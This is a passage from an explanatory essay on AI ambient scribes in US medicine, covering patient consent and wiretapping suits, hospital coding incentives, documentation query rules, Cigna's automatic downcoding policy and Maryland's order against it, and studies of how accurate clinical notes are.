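These are still allegations, and Sharp has declined to comment on the litigation. *Does AI belong in the exam room?* (Sisson) notes that Abridge publicly advises clinicians to follow their organisation's consent rules and offers a script that ends "Is that okay with you?" In October 2026, *Your AI scribe is saving you time* (Shryock, 2026) still described the case, and suits against two other Californian systems, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, as proposed class actions. In the *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) against those two, three patients object to confidential conversations being recorded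 and sent to outside companies. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports a similar suit in Pennsylvania.

A sentence saying that the patient consented would mainly serve the health system and the signing clinician. If the patient later complains, they can point to a dated line in a signed record as evidence that they obeyed the law. The vendor benefits for the same reason. The next clinician doesn't need the sentence to decide on treatment, and the coder can't bill for it. It does the patient little good even when it is true, and a false one turns her own medical record into evidence against her.

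There is also a practical reason to distrust a software-written statement that the patient consented to being recorded. Patients consent before the recording starts, so the audio often won't capture it. A model working only from the transcript would have no basis for the statement, so it probably came from a template or the clinician. If a template adds it to every note, it will appear whether or not anyone asked the patient, so it isn't evidence of consent.

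Long before scribes arrived, doctors were writing down conversations that patients don't remember. In 24 of the 356 very serious mistakes in the 2017 survey, the note described something, such as counselling or informed consent, that the patient said never happened. One note recorded a discussion of the risks and benefits of an injection, but the patient remembered the doctor saying only that he had given hundreds of them.

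Saucedo could find the disputed sentence because he could read his note, but a patient may struggle to prove that a note is wrong. In August 2026 a trial court in Washington State ruled that Gail Raphael had no right under the state's medical records law to a scribe's recording of her video visit, during which her doctor said she would stop treating her. Henry reports the ruling for the American Medical Association in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The association, which had filed a brief supporting the doctors' side, argued that a recording is a temporary aid, like dictation or handwritten notes, and contains none of the doctor's professional judgement. Doctors do use the audio that way, but a patient who disputes the note wants it as the only neutral account of the visit. The Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026) reports that some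 patients now make their own recordings, though few use apps for it yet and some hospitals might forbid it.

### When a patient's own interests conflict

Patients can want more than one thing, which makes it harder to write for them. Gerke and Simon discuss an invented patient who wonders whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing some new symptoms. The patient declines to be recorded because they don't want to talk about drugs on tape. An assistant replies that most patients consent, and the doctor says that she relies on the software and asks whether the patient is worried about "something specific". The patient gives in. When the doctor asks about other concerns at the end of the visit, the patient says there are none. The software could then produce an accurate note that omits the question the patient came to ask.

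*Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* describes similar behavior in real clinics, where patients ask for the scribe to be turned off partway through or hesitate when the subject is mental or sexual health. Low refusal rates can hide this. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites a rate below 0.5% at Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, where patients received a standard notice. Gerke and Simon's patient would have been counted among those who did not refuse. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that patients should be able to withdraw their consent, and that asking "once every 10 years is not enough".

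A patient who does speak freely gives up some privacy in the hope of better care, and she may not get it. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared notes from annual check-ups in Massachusetts. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* reports a total of 20,302 check-ups, 5,076 of them with an AI scribe. The scribes' notes contained more psychiatric symptoms on average, but those visits led to less diagnosis and treatment. The study is observational, so the doctors who used scribes may have practised differently, and some of the patients may not have needed treatment. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that someone has dealt with a symptom because it is in the note. Scribes can also leave such details out, as Ontario's tests found.

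The patient's interests can also conflict over money. The words "above goal on hydrochlorothiazide" help to justify billing the blood-pressure visit as a 99214. That costs the woman nothing extra if she pays a flat fee per visit, but it costs her more if she pays a percentage of the bill. The same words would help her if she later needed a drug that her insurer covered only after cheaper ones had failed. A vague note might save her a few dollars now but keep her from getting that drug later. Two of the mistakes in the 2017 survey could also have affected access to treatment. One patient, whose record contained the wrong body mass index, was told that it ruled out a place on a transplant list. Another wanted weight-loss surgery and found a note saying that they didn't. A patient seeking that surgery may find the phrase "morbid obesity" hurtful but still need it in the record, because insurers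 commonly require a documented diagnosis of severe obesity before they pay.

Comfort and candour conflict less often than doctors might fear. Huang and colleagues wrote neutral notes in which a man described as "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" was instead said to have eight to ten pain crises a year and typically need opioids for them. A "noncompliant" patient was instead said to have difficulty getting to the pharmacy. Both rewrites are kinder and tell the next doctor more. However, some judgements have no comfortable version. If the doctor suspects that the woman drinks more than two or three glasses of wine, a colleague choosing her next drug ought to know, but she will probably read the note too. Leaving the suspicion out protects her trust in the doctor at some risk to her health. A separate version for patients is one possible solution.

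Researchers have asked patients what they think of the scribe much more often than what the note should contain. At Stanford, *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* found that most patients considered the tool helpful and wanted it at future visits. However, most respondents were 70 or older, and the survey did not ask about privacy, trust or accuracy. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* surveyed patients at an academic medical centre before it introduced a scribe. Of 1,567 comments about benefits, 42% were about better human contact and 28% about more accurate notes. Of 1,330 comments about worries, 39% were about accuracy, 15% about privacy and security, and 13% about disliking being recorded. One patient hoped for "Nothing missed", which the patient with the question about mushrooms would not want.

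The comments that patients attach to their own records give some indication of what they want from a note. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* analysed 1,655 of them. About 36% pointed out errors or missing information or disagreed with the record, while 24% were complaints, some about wording or not being taken seriously. People rarely comment on a note they are happy with, so these figures are weak evidence of what satisfied patients value. Patients who reported an error commonly named it and supplied the correction, as in "It’s the left foot, not the right as it says in the note." Most of them were not asking for a gentler or longer note.

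## The hospital's case for recording everything that can be billed

Hospitals want a fuller note partly because clinicians don't write down all the work they do. If the doctor in the blood-pressure visit writes only "labs reviewed", neither the next doctor nor the coder can see her work on the low sodium. Naming the problem would not raise the bill for this visit, but for a hospitalized patient it could raise the payment for the whole stay. Because the same sentence serves both care and revenue, hospitals see no conflict between them here.

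A physician writing for HLTH (2026), a health-industry events and media company, says scribes correct a long-standing problem and describes the result as "finally getting paid for conditions we were already treating". KevinMD's *The ROI of ambient AI in health care and autonomous coding* (2026) calls this lost income a "quiet revenue drain" and attributes it to vague diagnoses, unrecorded secondary conditions and cautious choices of visit level. Vague records can also hurt a hospital's reputation, because public comparisons of death rates usually adjust for how ill the patients were. A hospital that treats very sick people but records their illnesses vaguely can therefore look dangerous.

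### How specialists asked for missing diagnoses

Long before language models, US hospitals used specialists to look for conditions that doctors had not named in the chart. The specialists called this work clinical documentation improvement, and now prefer "clinical documentation integrity". Often nurses or coders by training, they read charts during or after a patient's stay and sent the doctor a query when they found signs of such a condition.

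A tired doctor will agree to many suggestions. Murphy, in *Is a computer-generated nudge a query?*, recalls that harried physicians used to ask "just tell me what to write". Murphy once directed ACDIS, the specialists' association. ACDIS writes the rules on queries with AHIMA, the association for people who manage health records, and the central rule is that a query must not lead the doctor to an answer. Hospitals were familiar with this rule well before scribes arrived, as training material from Coding Clinic Advisor (2018) shows.

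The latest version, AHIMA and ACDIS's *Guidelines for Achieving a Compliant Query Practice* (2026), came out in August. It would allow a query about the woman's sodium to give the result, its date and its place in the chart, add that the doctor had stopped hydrochlorothiazide, and ask what condition these facts represent. The query could offer "hyponatraemia" as one answer, but its title could not name the condition, and its text could not mention payment or quality scores. It also could not ask "Does the patient have hyponatraemia?", because a yes/no question may not introduce a new diagnosis. Specialists must also give findings without interpreting them, so they write "heart rate 120" and leave the word "tachycardia" to the doctor.

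The rules also bar specialists from repeating a question to wear a doctor down, and from mining, which means searching old records for diagnoses to bring forward when nothing in the current visit prompts the search.

A multiple-choice query needs only one diagnosis that the chart supports, plus a choice such as "other". "Not clinically significant" is optional, and one of the example queries offers just "chronic respiratory failure" and "other explanation of clinical findings". The associations have a sensible reason for not requiring more choices, because it would be absurd to offer hypernatraemia (high sodium) for a patient whose sodium is low, at 122. Still, a busy doctor choosing between a named diagnosis and a blank box will probably choose the named diagnosis.

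These are professional guidelines, not law, and AHIMA and ACDIS object to payers denying claims over small departures from them. But Livanta (2024), a contractor that reviews hospital claims for Medicare, used an earlier edition as its reference, and Murphy reports that payers already deny claims because of leading queries.

### When software makes the suggestion

A specialist's query often arrives after the patient has gone home, when the doctor may barely remember the case. Vendors argue that a prompt during the visit is better for everyone, since the doctor can still ask another question or repeat a test. William Morris, Ambience's chief medical officer, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Ambience launches AI-powered ICD-10 coding assistant for inpatient care* that the hard question for clinicians is "what should I have said in that office?" 3M's *Compliant CDI Concepts for CAPD*, an earlier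 vendor paper, describes prompts that appear within seconds, before the doctor finishes the note, and likens them to a specialist "at the elbow".

But when the prompt comes first, nobody can tell whether the doctor would have made the diagnosis unaided. A late query leaves the original note as evidence of what she thought without help. Errors also spread more easily with prompts. According to 3M, some products trigger a prompt at a fixed clinical threshold. A badly chosen threshold would produce the same poor suggestion for every patient who crosses it, whereas a specialist would have looked at each chart.

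A scribe can add a diagnosis to the draft without asking the doctor. If the doctor tells the woman that her sodium is "a little low", the scribe could write "hyponatraemia", and the word would stay unless the doctor noticed and deleted it. AHIMA and ACDIS count any message as a query if it presents a clinician with a specific diagnosis to consider for a specific patient, whatever the vendor calls it. By that definition, a draft containing a diagnosis that the doctor never made seems to be a query too. Under their guidelines, the hospital is accountable for every automated query and should not assume that a vendor's product complies.

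Murphy points to an earlier standards paper by the same associations, which exempts clinical alerts from the query rules and gives hyponatraemia as an example. The exemption makes sense because software that detects dangerously low sodium should tell the doctor immediately. But the same blood test can also trigger a prompt to document the condition for billing, and a vendor could present that prompt as a clinical alert. Murphy thinks technology companies that want to avoid the query process should share liability for wrong diagnoses, which now falls on the clinician.

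### What hospitals and vendors told insurers

In its August 2026 fact sheet, the American Hospital Association argues that codes are rising because hospital patients are sicker, as the population ages, chronic disease becomes more common, and simpler cases move to outpatient clinics. It also cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, which it describes as a standard measure of how sick patients are. This is weak evidence, because the index averages the payment weights of the diagnosis groups that hospitals bill, so it rises when coding becomes fuller even if patients are no sicker. The move to outpatient care is a better argument, because it would leave hospitals with harder cases regardless of how they are coded.

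The association counters the insurers by citing a 2025 report from MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare. MedPAC reported that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans. That is a fair reason to distrust insurers' motives, but it doesn't show that hospitals' codes are correct.

Hospitals are more persuasive on the anaemia codes. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers, had argued in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* that hospitals were coding more complex admissions without the extra care that complexity normally requires. Its main example was anaemia after childbirth, where diagnoses rose much faster than transfusions. *Payer study* (HFMA, 2026) quotes a response from Shawn Stack of HFMA, the association for hospital finance staff, who says doctors treat many such cases with iron, medication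 or observation. *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) quotes Keisha Downes, a vice-president at Beth Israel Lahey Health, who says that under the coding guidelines a condition counts if it needs clinical evaluation, treatment, diagnostic tests, a longer stay, or more nursing care and monitoring. A transfusion, Downes writes, is "one possible intervention, not the diagnostic threshold". This establishes that a diagnosis without a transfusion can be valid, but somebody would have to read the charts to find out how many were.

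Billing companies responded in September, after Blue Cross linked AI-assisted coding to an estimated $942 million in extra costs. According to LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, the companies insist that their tools can correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is the problem. They have a point about the system, because a hospital that omits a valid complication loses money under the payment rules that payers chose. But with this defence they also concede much of the insurers' complaint that fuller records can raise costs without any change in care.

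### How common is undercoding?

The case depends on clinicians undercoding a great deal, and few people have measured how much they undercode. In Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes*, Charles Frazier, Riverside Health's chief medical information officer, attributes the health system's higher coding intensity to documentation that "is more complete", but that is an executive's interpretation. Analysts at the data company Trilliant Health, who blamed undercoding on thin notes and fear of the fraud laws, were also proposing an explanation for rising codes in billing data.

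An older government review gives a better idea of how often doctors bill at the wrong level. The inspector general of the US health department had professional coders check the records behind a sample of visits that doctors billed to Medicare in 2010. Doctors had billed about 15% of the visits at too low a level and about 26% at too high a level. Medicare has since replaced the rules those coders applied to office visits. The coders also had no way to know about work that doctors did but didn't write down, such as managing a low sodium, and this limitation favours the hospitals' argument. Comparing recordings of visits with the bills would reveal such cases, if somebody kept the recordings.

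The insurers' figures offer hospitals some support. HFMA reports that the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth in complex coding recorded anaemia in 4% of maternity admissions in spring 2022, against 7.9% at the others. If their patients were similar, the first group had been missing about half the cases that the others recorded. By early 2025 its rate had reached 12.3%, while the rate at the others had barely changed, at 8.2%. Catching up with the others could explain roughly half of the first group's increase. The rest needs another explanation, unless the other hospitals are still undercoding. Razia Hashmi, Blue Cross's vice-president of clinical affairs, concedes that there may be "an element of correct coding" in Blue Cross's findings but considers upcoding more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

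Undercoding is probably a bigger problem in offices than in hospitals. Hospitals have employed documentation specialists for years. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* cites another inspector general's report showing that Medicare stays billed at the highest severity rose almost 20% between 2014 and 2019, before ambient scribes were common. Office visits are too short for a specialist to review the chart while the patient is there, so a scribe has more undercoding to correct there.

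### When a low sodium may become a diagnosis

The main legal limit on bills to Medicare is the False Claims Act, which prohibits knowingly submitting false claims to the federal government. "Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. An honest mistake does not violate the Act, although a provider that discovers an overpayment must return it. Violators owe up to three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. No comparable law punishes undercoding, so a doctor who fears liability has good reason to bill low. The Act generally doesn't reach bills to ordinary private insurers, such as those in the Blue Cross analyses; contracts and other fraud laws govern those bills.

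HFMA quotes Trilliant's view that fraud is an unlikely explanation for rising codes, because it would take a conspiracy involving software companies or doctors at unrelated health systems. But liability under the Act doesn't require a conspiracy. Several hospitals could each buy similar software and recklessly ignore signs that its suggestions were wrong.

Whether a coder may legally report the woman's sodium as a diagnosis depends less on the number than on what the doctor concluded and did. CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026) has separate sections for additional hospital diagnoses and outpatient visits. In hospital, coders leave out an abnormal result unless the clinician indicates that it matters, but if the clinician has ordered more tests or treatment, they may ask whether to add it. In an office, the condition must require or affect the patient's care,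 and coders may not report a diagnosis that the doctor calls only "probable".

The doctor can properly write "hyponatraemia" because she acted on the woman's result, and the coder can then report it. The coder's preferred wording, "hyponatraemia due to diuretic", is too certain, because the doctor said only that the diuretic had *probably* lowered the woman's sodium.

Suppose the same woman is in hospital with pneumonia. A routine test shows a sodium of 133, the next morning's is 136, and nobody does anything about either. Diagnosing hyponatraemia from the first result is medically defensible, but the diagnosis doesn't belong on the bill because it made no difference to her care. If software suggests it and a doctor accepts it with a click, the hospital could receive extra money for a complication that nobody managed. A single claim like this is probably a mistake, to be corrected and the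 money repaid. If the hospital's audits keep finding such claims and it doesn't change the software, the government could argue that it acted with reckless disregard.

Real cases are harder because hospital patients often have daily blood tests anyway, and a coder could describe the second test as monitoring. Blue Cross worries about this kind of diagnosis. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes its complaint that added conditions "may be derived from single laboratory values", which software can easily detect.

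### Do the tools also look for codes to remove?

Critics suspect that the tools look mainly for missing revenue. A June article from HLTH (2026) describes software that scans laboratory results, notes and earlier admissions for additional billable diagnoses, and mentions a scribe vendor that advertises $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician. Searching earlier admissions amounts to mining if nothing in the current stay prompts it. In *Ambient AI is coding for payers, not patients* (Shryock, 2026), Jay Anders argues that scribes work backwards from billing needs instead of starting from the complete clinical picture. Anders is chief medical officer of another software company, Medicomp Systems, and may have a commercial interest in saying so. AHIMA and ACDIS also warn in their guidelines that a tool's design may put reimbursement ahead of clinical accuracy. Their warning is harder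 to dismiss because their members find missing diagnoses for a living.

Defenders can answer that proper documentation work also removes diagnoses. The guidelines describe a chart that lists acute respiratory failure although the patient is breathing 12 times a minute with normal blood gases. The specialist asks the doctor to support the diagnosis or rule it out. Hospitals have a financial reason to do this, since unsupported codes invite denials and audits. Ambience Healthcare says its hospital product attaches a clinical rationale and references to every diagnosis it suggests. That helps a doctor reject a bad suggestion, but it doesn't show whether the software also challenges unsupported diagnoses already in the chart.

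The hospital also has a stronger financial incentive to add diagnoses than to remove them. A valid extra diagnosis can bring in money immediately, whereas removing an unsupported one costs money now and saves it only if an auditor would have caught the error. But a tool that adds more codes than it removes isn't necessarily biased, because an accurate tool would do the same if doctors mostly undercode. A fairer test would use charts in which independent reviewers had already marked both the missing diagnoses and the unsupported ones, and measure what share of each the software found.

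## The payer's case for a note that supports only the care given

Software that accurately finds missing diagnoses can still raise costs without helping patients. In the pneumonia example, nobody acted on the woman's low sodium, so coding it would have raised the hospital's payment without changing her care. Insurers, public programmes and employers who buy health cover for their staff believe the price should rise only when the patient receives more care, so they object to paying more in such cases even when the diagnosis is correct.

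The payer's argument holds even if no one lies. Payers set their prices when notes left out many milder complications, so the fee for a simple hospital stay had to cover many patients who had them. If hospitals now record those complications, the same patients move into better-paid groups and the total bill rises, although treating them costs no more than before. A hospital can fairly answer that it is following the payment rules, but if every hospital's records improve, the old prices become too high.

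In January 2026, Paige Nong and Hannah Neprash, health policy researchers at the University of Minnesota, argued that vendors often market AI scribes as a route to "higher-intensity billing", and that the organisation adopting one "stands to capture much, if not all, of the additional spending". That spending may buy only "a more lucrative service code for an otherwise-identical office visit". Awesome Capital's *AI Scribes Boost Physician RVUs but Could Also Raise Healthcare Costs* (2026), a repost of a Medscape article, quotes their paper.

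Nong and Neprash were making a policy argument, not reporting a measurement, and they may overstate how much of the added revenue adopters keep. In NIHCM's *Exclusive Interview with the Researcher*, Neprash puts the price of a scribe at $300 to $500 per user per month, or $3,600 to $6,000 a year. Holmgren and colleagues estimated that one Californian health system gained only $3,044 in revenue per physician per year. They used Medicare prices, and private insurers generally pay more, so the true gain was probably larger. Even so, much of it may go to the software vendor. Premium payers and taxpayers fund the increase whether the vendor or the health system keeps it.

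Some patients would notice the cost immediately. Neprash gives the example of a preventive visit that a scribe helps turn into a visit for a medical problem. Most US health plans must cover a routine check-up in full, but they can charge the patient for treating a problem that comes up during it. A patient who mentions a sore knee at her check-up may not learn that she had a second, billable visit until the bill arrives.

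### Cigna's automatic cut

Insurers have begun to act on this view. When Blue Cross Blue Shield published its $942 million estimate in September 2026, Cigna, another of the largest US insurers, had been cutting claims for almost a year.

Cigna's policy took effect on 1 October 2025 and covers visits billed at levels 4 and 5, including the codes 99214 and 99215. In *Policy brief*, an *npj Digital Medicine* article about scribes and a "coding arms race", Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) write that Cigna automatically reduces many such claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one. Under Cigna's own notice, reproduced in Experity's *July Industry Notes* (2025), the company can instead reduce a claim when "the encounter criteria on the claim" do not support the code, so it can make the first decision without reading the note.

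Cigna reviews a year of claims to find doctors who bill the higher levels more often than their peers for diagnoses that don't usually need complex decisions, according to Pierce in *Cigna Clarifies Terms, Conditions of Its High-Level E/M Downcoding Policy*. Cantrell (2025) reports in *Cigna’s downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups* that Cigna's examples include earache and sore throat. When one of these doctors bills a high-level visit that fails Cigna's criteria, Cigna pays for the level below and records the change on the payment statement. The doctor can then ask for reconsideration by sending the note, which had to be faxed when the policy launched. The ACR, a radiologists' association, explains that Cigna pays the difference if the note supports the original code, and that the doctor can appeal if Cigna upholds the cut.

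Cigna expected the policy to affect fewer than 3% of the clinicians who bill levels 4 and 5. A doctor whose claims are reduced can ask for an exemption after five reductions, or after five appeals in Pierce's account. Cigna then checks a sample of the notes and grants the exemption if the doctor had billed at least 80% of the reduced claims correctly. This standard is demanding, because a doctor who had billed 75% of them correctly would stay in the programme even though Cigna had been wrong to reduce most of them.

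Suppose a younger patient with a Cigna plan had the same blood-pressure visit, with a doctor whom Cigna had flagged. The visit would still qualify as a 99214, partly because her blood pressure is above goal. But the claim wouldn't show that, because the US diagnosis code for ordinary high blood pressure is the same whether or not the treatment is working. If Cigna treated that diagnosis as routine, it would pay for a 99213, and the doctor would have to send the note to recover the difference. Adding "hyponatraemia" to the claim might have made the visit look complex enough to avoid the cut. A check that ignores the note can therefore encourage the extra diagnoses that payers complain about.

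Comparing doctors with their peers has another weakness. Early adopters of scribes will stand out if their billing levels rise, whether they have corrected years of undercoding or started upcoding. Once most of their peers have scribes too, the average will rise and the same billing levels will look normal.

### What doctors and regulators objected to

In a letter, the American Medical Association (2025) called on Cigna to withdraw the policy. It pointed out that under the association's own coding rules, a final diagnosis doesn't determine how complex a visit was. A doctor may have to do a lot of work to establish that alarming symptoms have a harmless cause. If a man arrives with chest pain and leaves with a diagnosis of heartburn, the claim may show only the heartburn. This is a good reply to any payer who equates care with treatment, because ruling out a heart attack is care even if the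 patient needs only an antacid.

In a related complaint, the family doctors' academy told Cigna that one visit can cover several chronic conditions, coordination with specialists and a conversation about mental health, and that the main diagnosis on the claim shows little of this. The Texas Medical Association asked Cigna to instead train the few doctors who make coding errors.

The American Medical Association and Cigna agree on more than their letters suggest. The association did not want Cigna to demand notes for every visit, which it thought would waste both sides' time. It proposed that insurers ask for records only from doctors whose billing differs sharply from their peers', and cut a payment only after reading the note. Cigna also says it targets outliers. They disagree mainly about who holds the money until someone reads the note.

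Neighbouring visit levels usually differ by tens of dollars, and a practice can easily spend that much in staff time on finding the note, faxing it and following up. Some practices will therefore accept a cut they could have reversed, so a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that Cigna's cuts were correct.

Maryland's insurance regulator sided with the doctors on timing. In the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026), Cigna confirmed that it lowered codes on its internal assessment alone and left doctors to appeal. State law gives an insurer 30 days to pay a claim, refuse all or part of it with a reason, or ask for specific further information. The law does not list changing the code and paying for a cheaper service as an option. Cigna agreed to pay an $80,000 penalty and to stop the automatic reductions in Maryland.

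Hille and Bazos (2026), in *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*, report that Cigna also reprocessed the affected claims back to the policy's first day. Cigna told them that the policy promotes accurate payment, affects about 1% of the physicians in its national network, and would continue in Maryland as "limited reviews of certain claims". The regulator had looked at the state's four other largest insurers and found that none were downcoding. ResourcePro's *Maryland Bans Health Insurance “Downcoding”* reports that the regulator later reminded all payers of the ban.

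In California, Cigna postponed the policy for plans it insures itself after the state's medical association questioned the policy's legality. BenefitsPRO (2025) reports that Cigna kept offering it to employers who pay their workers' claims directly and hire Cigna to run the plan.

The Maryland regulator ruled on procedure and did not decide whether the doctors' codes were right. An insurer there can still ask for the note if it reasonably suspects improper coding. If an audit finds a pattern, the insurer can demand medical records with every claim from that doctor. So such rulings will probably lead payers to examine more notes, which gives doctors a stronger reason to write them with the payer in mind.

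### When insurers want more diagnoses

An insurer that disputes a diagnosis on one bill may profit from the same diagnosis under risk adjustment. If the draft's false "major depressive disorder, moderate" had stayed in the 68-year-old woman's note, Medicare would have paid her insurer more the next year without the insurer paying the doctor more. Dai and colleagues note that doctors share this money only if their contracts with the plan provide for it. The insurer would have had little financial reason to question the diagnosis, apart from the risk of an audit.

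Medicare Advantage insurers look for additional diagnoses themselves, by sending staff to assess members at home and by reviewing old charts for conditions that never reached a claim. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that both practices raise risk scores and payments. Chart review resembles the mining that AHIMA and ACDIS forbid hospital documentation specialists to do. Medicare tries to offset the effect by reducing all the plans' scores, which also penalises insurers that code conservatively.

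MedPAC's 2025 estimate that Medicare overpaid Medicare Advantage plans by roughly $40 billion comes from comparing members' risk scores with those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The American Hospital Association blames "upcoding" for the overpayment, but the difference in scores includes correct diagnoses that doctors in traditional Medicare had no reason to record, so the estimate doesn't measure fraud. Insurers can make this defense, as hospitals do when they say that their records have become more complete. But by the principle that insurers apply to hospitals, Medicare should not pay more for a fuller list of diagnoses unless the patients receive more care.

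Some governments allege that insurers went further. In March 2026 Aetna agreed to pay $117.7 million to resolve allegations under the False Claims Act. In May Massachusetts sued UnitedHealthcare, accusing it of fraudulently obtaining $100 million from the state's Medicaid programme for people on low incomes. In June HCC Buddy reported that Elevance had paid Medicare $342 million to avoid a sanction over risk adjustment. A settlement is not proof of wrongdoing, and Massachusetts still has to prove its case.

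The hospital association also cites investor reports and an earnings call from UnitedHealth, Elevance and Molina as evidence that insurers tell investors their members are sicker but deny it to hospitals. But an insurer's members could be getting sicker while some hospitals bill too much.

Employers who pay claims directly receive no risk-adjustment money, so an unnecessary diagnosis can only cost them. Their interests are therefore closer to the principle that a note should support only the care given than are those of the insurers who usually argue for it.

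### Writing for the payer's software

Payers do much of their automated checking on claims, because codes are easy to compare. According to HCC Buddy, a website for coders, a serious diagnosis draws attention when there is no matching drug, test or procedure. This check applies the payers' principle, but claims miss some kinds of care. A woman who takes iron tablets from a supermarket for anaemia after childbirth has had treatment, but her insurer will never receive a claim for them.

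Notes matter more when a payer audits a claim or decides whether to approve a treatment in advance (prior authorisation). The practice sends the treatment code, the diagnosis and often parts of the note. The insurer, or a company it hires, checks these against written criteria, such as whether the patient has already tried a cheaper drug. Software can do some of the matching and pass unclear requests to a nurse or doctor.

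These reviewers may have a financial stake in the answer. Miller, Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *Inside the Company Helping America’s Biggest Health Insurers Deny Coverage for Treatments*, investigated EviCore, a company that reviews requests for several large insurers. It promised them that every dollar they spent on it would save $3 in medical and other costs. Under some of its contracts, EviCore earned more when it refused more care. In Arkansas it had turned down almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021, compared with about 7% at Medicare Advantage plans nationally in 2022. The two groups of requests may have differed, so the gap doesn't prove that EviCore refused necessary care.

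A better note helps only if somebody uses it. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) found in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that Cigna's doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told them.

Insurers publish little about how their software processes the text of a note, so outsiders can't easily judge how well it works on drafts from AI scribes. Their written rules give some idea of what it might check for. Cigna's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2025), its general policy on paying for visits, prohibits "cloned" notes, which can include notes whose wording is merely similar to a previous entry. This is a reasonable precaution against doctors who copy last month's examination and bill for a new one. However, a patient whose diabetes hasn't changed since spring should have a similar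 note in autumn. If a scribe describes it in the same words each time, an honest record could look copied, and the easiest way to avoid suspicion would be to reword sentences that were already clear.

The same policy still cites the 1997 federal documentation guidelines, which counted examination findings, alongside the newer rules for office visits. A cautious practice may therefore keep the long list of normal findings, even though the visit level no longer depends on it. With a scribe, the list takes the doctor almost no effort to produce, but the next clinician still has to read it.

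*An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analysed clinicians' discussions of AI scribes. Several doubted that the software let them see more patients, but many valued it for capturing the language that payment and compliance rules require. Cantrell advises family doctors to respond to Cigna by making sure that their records clearly justify the level they bill. This is sound advice, but it will tend to make notes longer. A practice that revises its templates after repeated payment cuts has no financial reason to include the warning about SSRIs.

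Public programmes are moving in the same direction. Medicare now has its own AI-assisted model, called WISeR, for approving some treatments in advance. HCC Buddy reported in July that WISeR was still in force while Congress moved to repeal it.

### Who ends up paying

When an insurer succeeds in cutting a payment, a patient who pays a percentage of the bill can save money, but any false diagnosis stays in her chart. Doctors in the insurer's network generally can't charge her for the difference. Hille and Bazos suggest that downcoding could raise patients' costs, but a spokesman for the Maryland regulator told them that the effect depends on the service and the patient's coverage. The regulator doesn't know how many residents the policy affected.

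The benefit to premium payers is also uncertain. An employer that pays claims directly keeps most of the saving, but in other plans the insurer receives it first. US law requires insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement, depending on the type of plan, or refund the difference. This rule limits how much of the saving insurers can keep. It also weakens their incentive to hold down spending over the long run, because higher medical costs justify higher premiums.

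Dai and colleagues expect payers to respond to higher coding with lower basic fees as well as individual cuts. Suppose scribes raise the average bill by 3% and payers reduce every fee by 3%. A large hospital group with a scribe and a team of documentation specialists earns about the same as before, but a small clinic that couldn't afford either is paid 3% less for the same care. Safety-net clinics, which treat many poor and uninsured patients, are among those most likely to adopt scribes late. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* argues more generally that notes optimised by algorithms "may shift costs rather than eliminate them".

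Payers could protect patients better by reading charts than by downcoding claims automatically. Dai and colleagues want audits to test whether care was medically necessary, and want regulators to make downcoding criteria public and open to appeal. One Blue Cross plan worked with an obstetrician to audit a hospital system with unusually high rates of anaemia after childbirth, and reported that fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria. This is the plan's own account of a single outlier, but the audit checked whether the diagnoses were right, which automatic downcoding doesn't do.

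## How often notes are wrong, and whom the errors hurt

Checking a note against the visit takes a recording or a witness. A few research teams have arranged for one, and they found many errors in notes that people wrote without AI.

### Notes written by people

Saul Weiner and colleagues sent trained actors to 36 doctors as patients and had them secretly record the visits (*How accurate is the medical record?*, 2020). The researchers compared 105 notes with the recordings and found that the doctors had left out 455 findings and written down 181 that never occurred. That is about six errors a note, and nine notes in ten had at least one.

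The team also compared the visit level supported by each note with the level supported by the recording. The note supported a higher level in 21 visits and a lower one in 4. The notes supported level 4 for 40 visits, but the recordings supported it for only 23. Random errors would have lowered the level about as often as they raised it, so the errors were biased towards larger bills. The bias need not have come from dishonesty, because the billing rules still rewarded long histories and examinations, and templates made them easy to produce.

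In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) had observers follow nine emergency doctors in training through 180 visits at two hospitals. They told the doctors that the study was about how the doctors spent their time. According to their notes, the doctors asked about 1,961 body systems, such as the heart or the skin, and recordings of the visits confirmed 755 of these (38.5%). The notes also listed 1,429 examinations of a kind that an observer could see, and the observers confirmed 760 of them (53.2%).

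The first figure counts the stock phrase "all other systems negative" as a claim that the doctor covered all 14 systems. Without that assumption, the figure rises to 54.2%. Most of the observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a quick manoeuvre, and three of the original 12 doctors withdrew their data when they learned the study's real purpose. Human scribes helped with about half the notes, and those notes were about as inaccurate as the rest.

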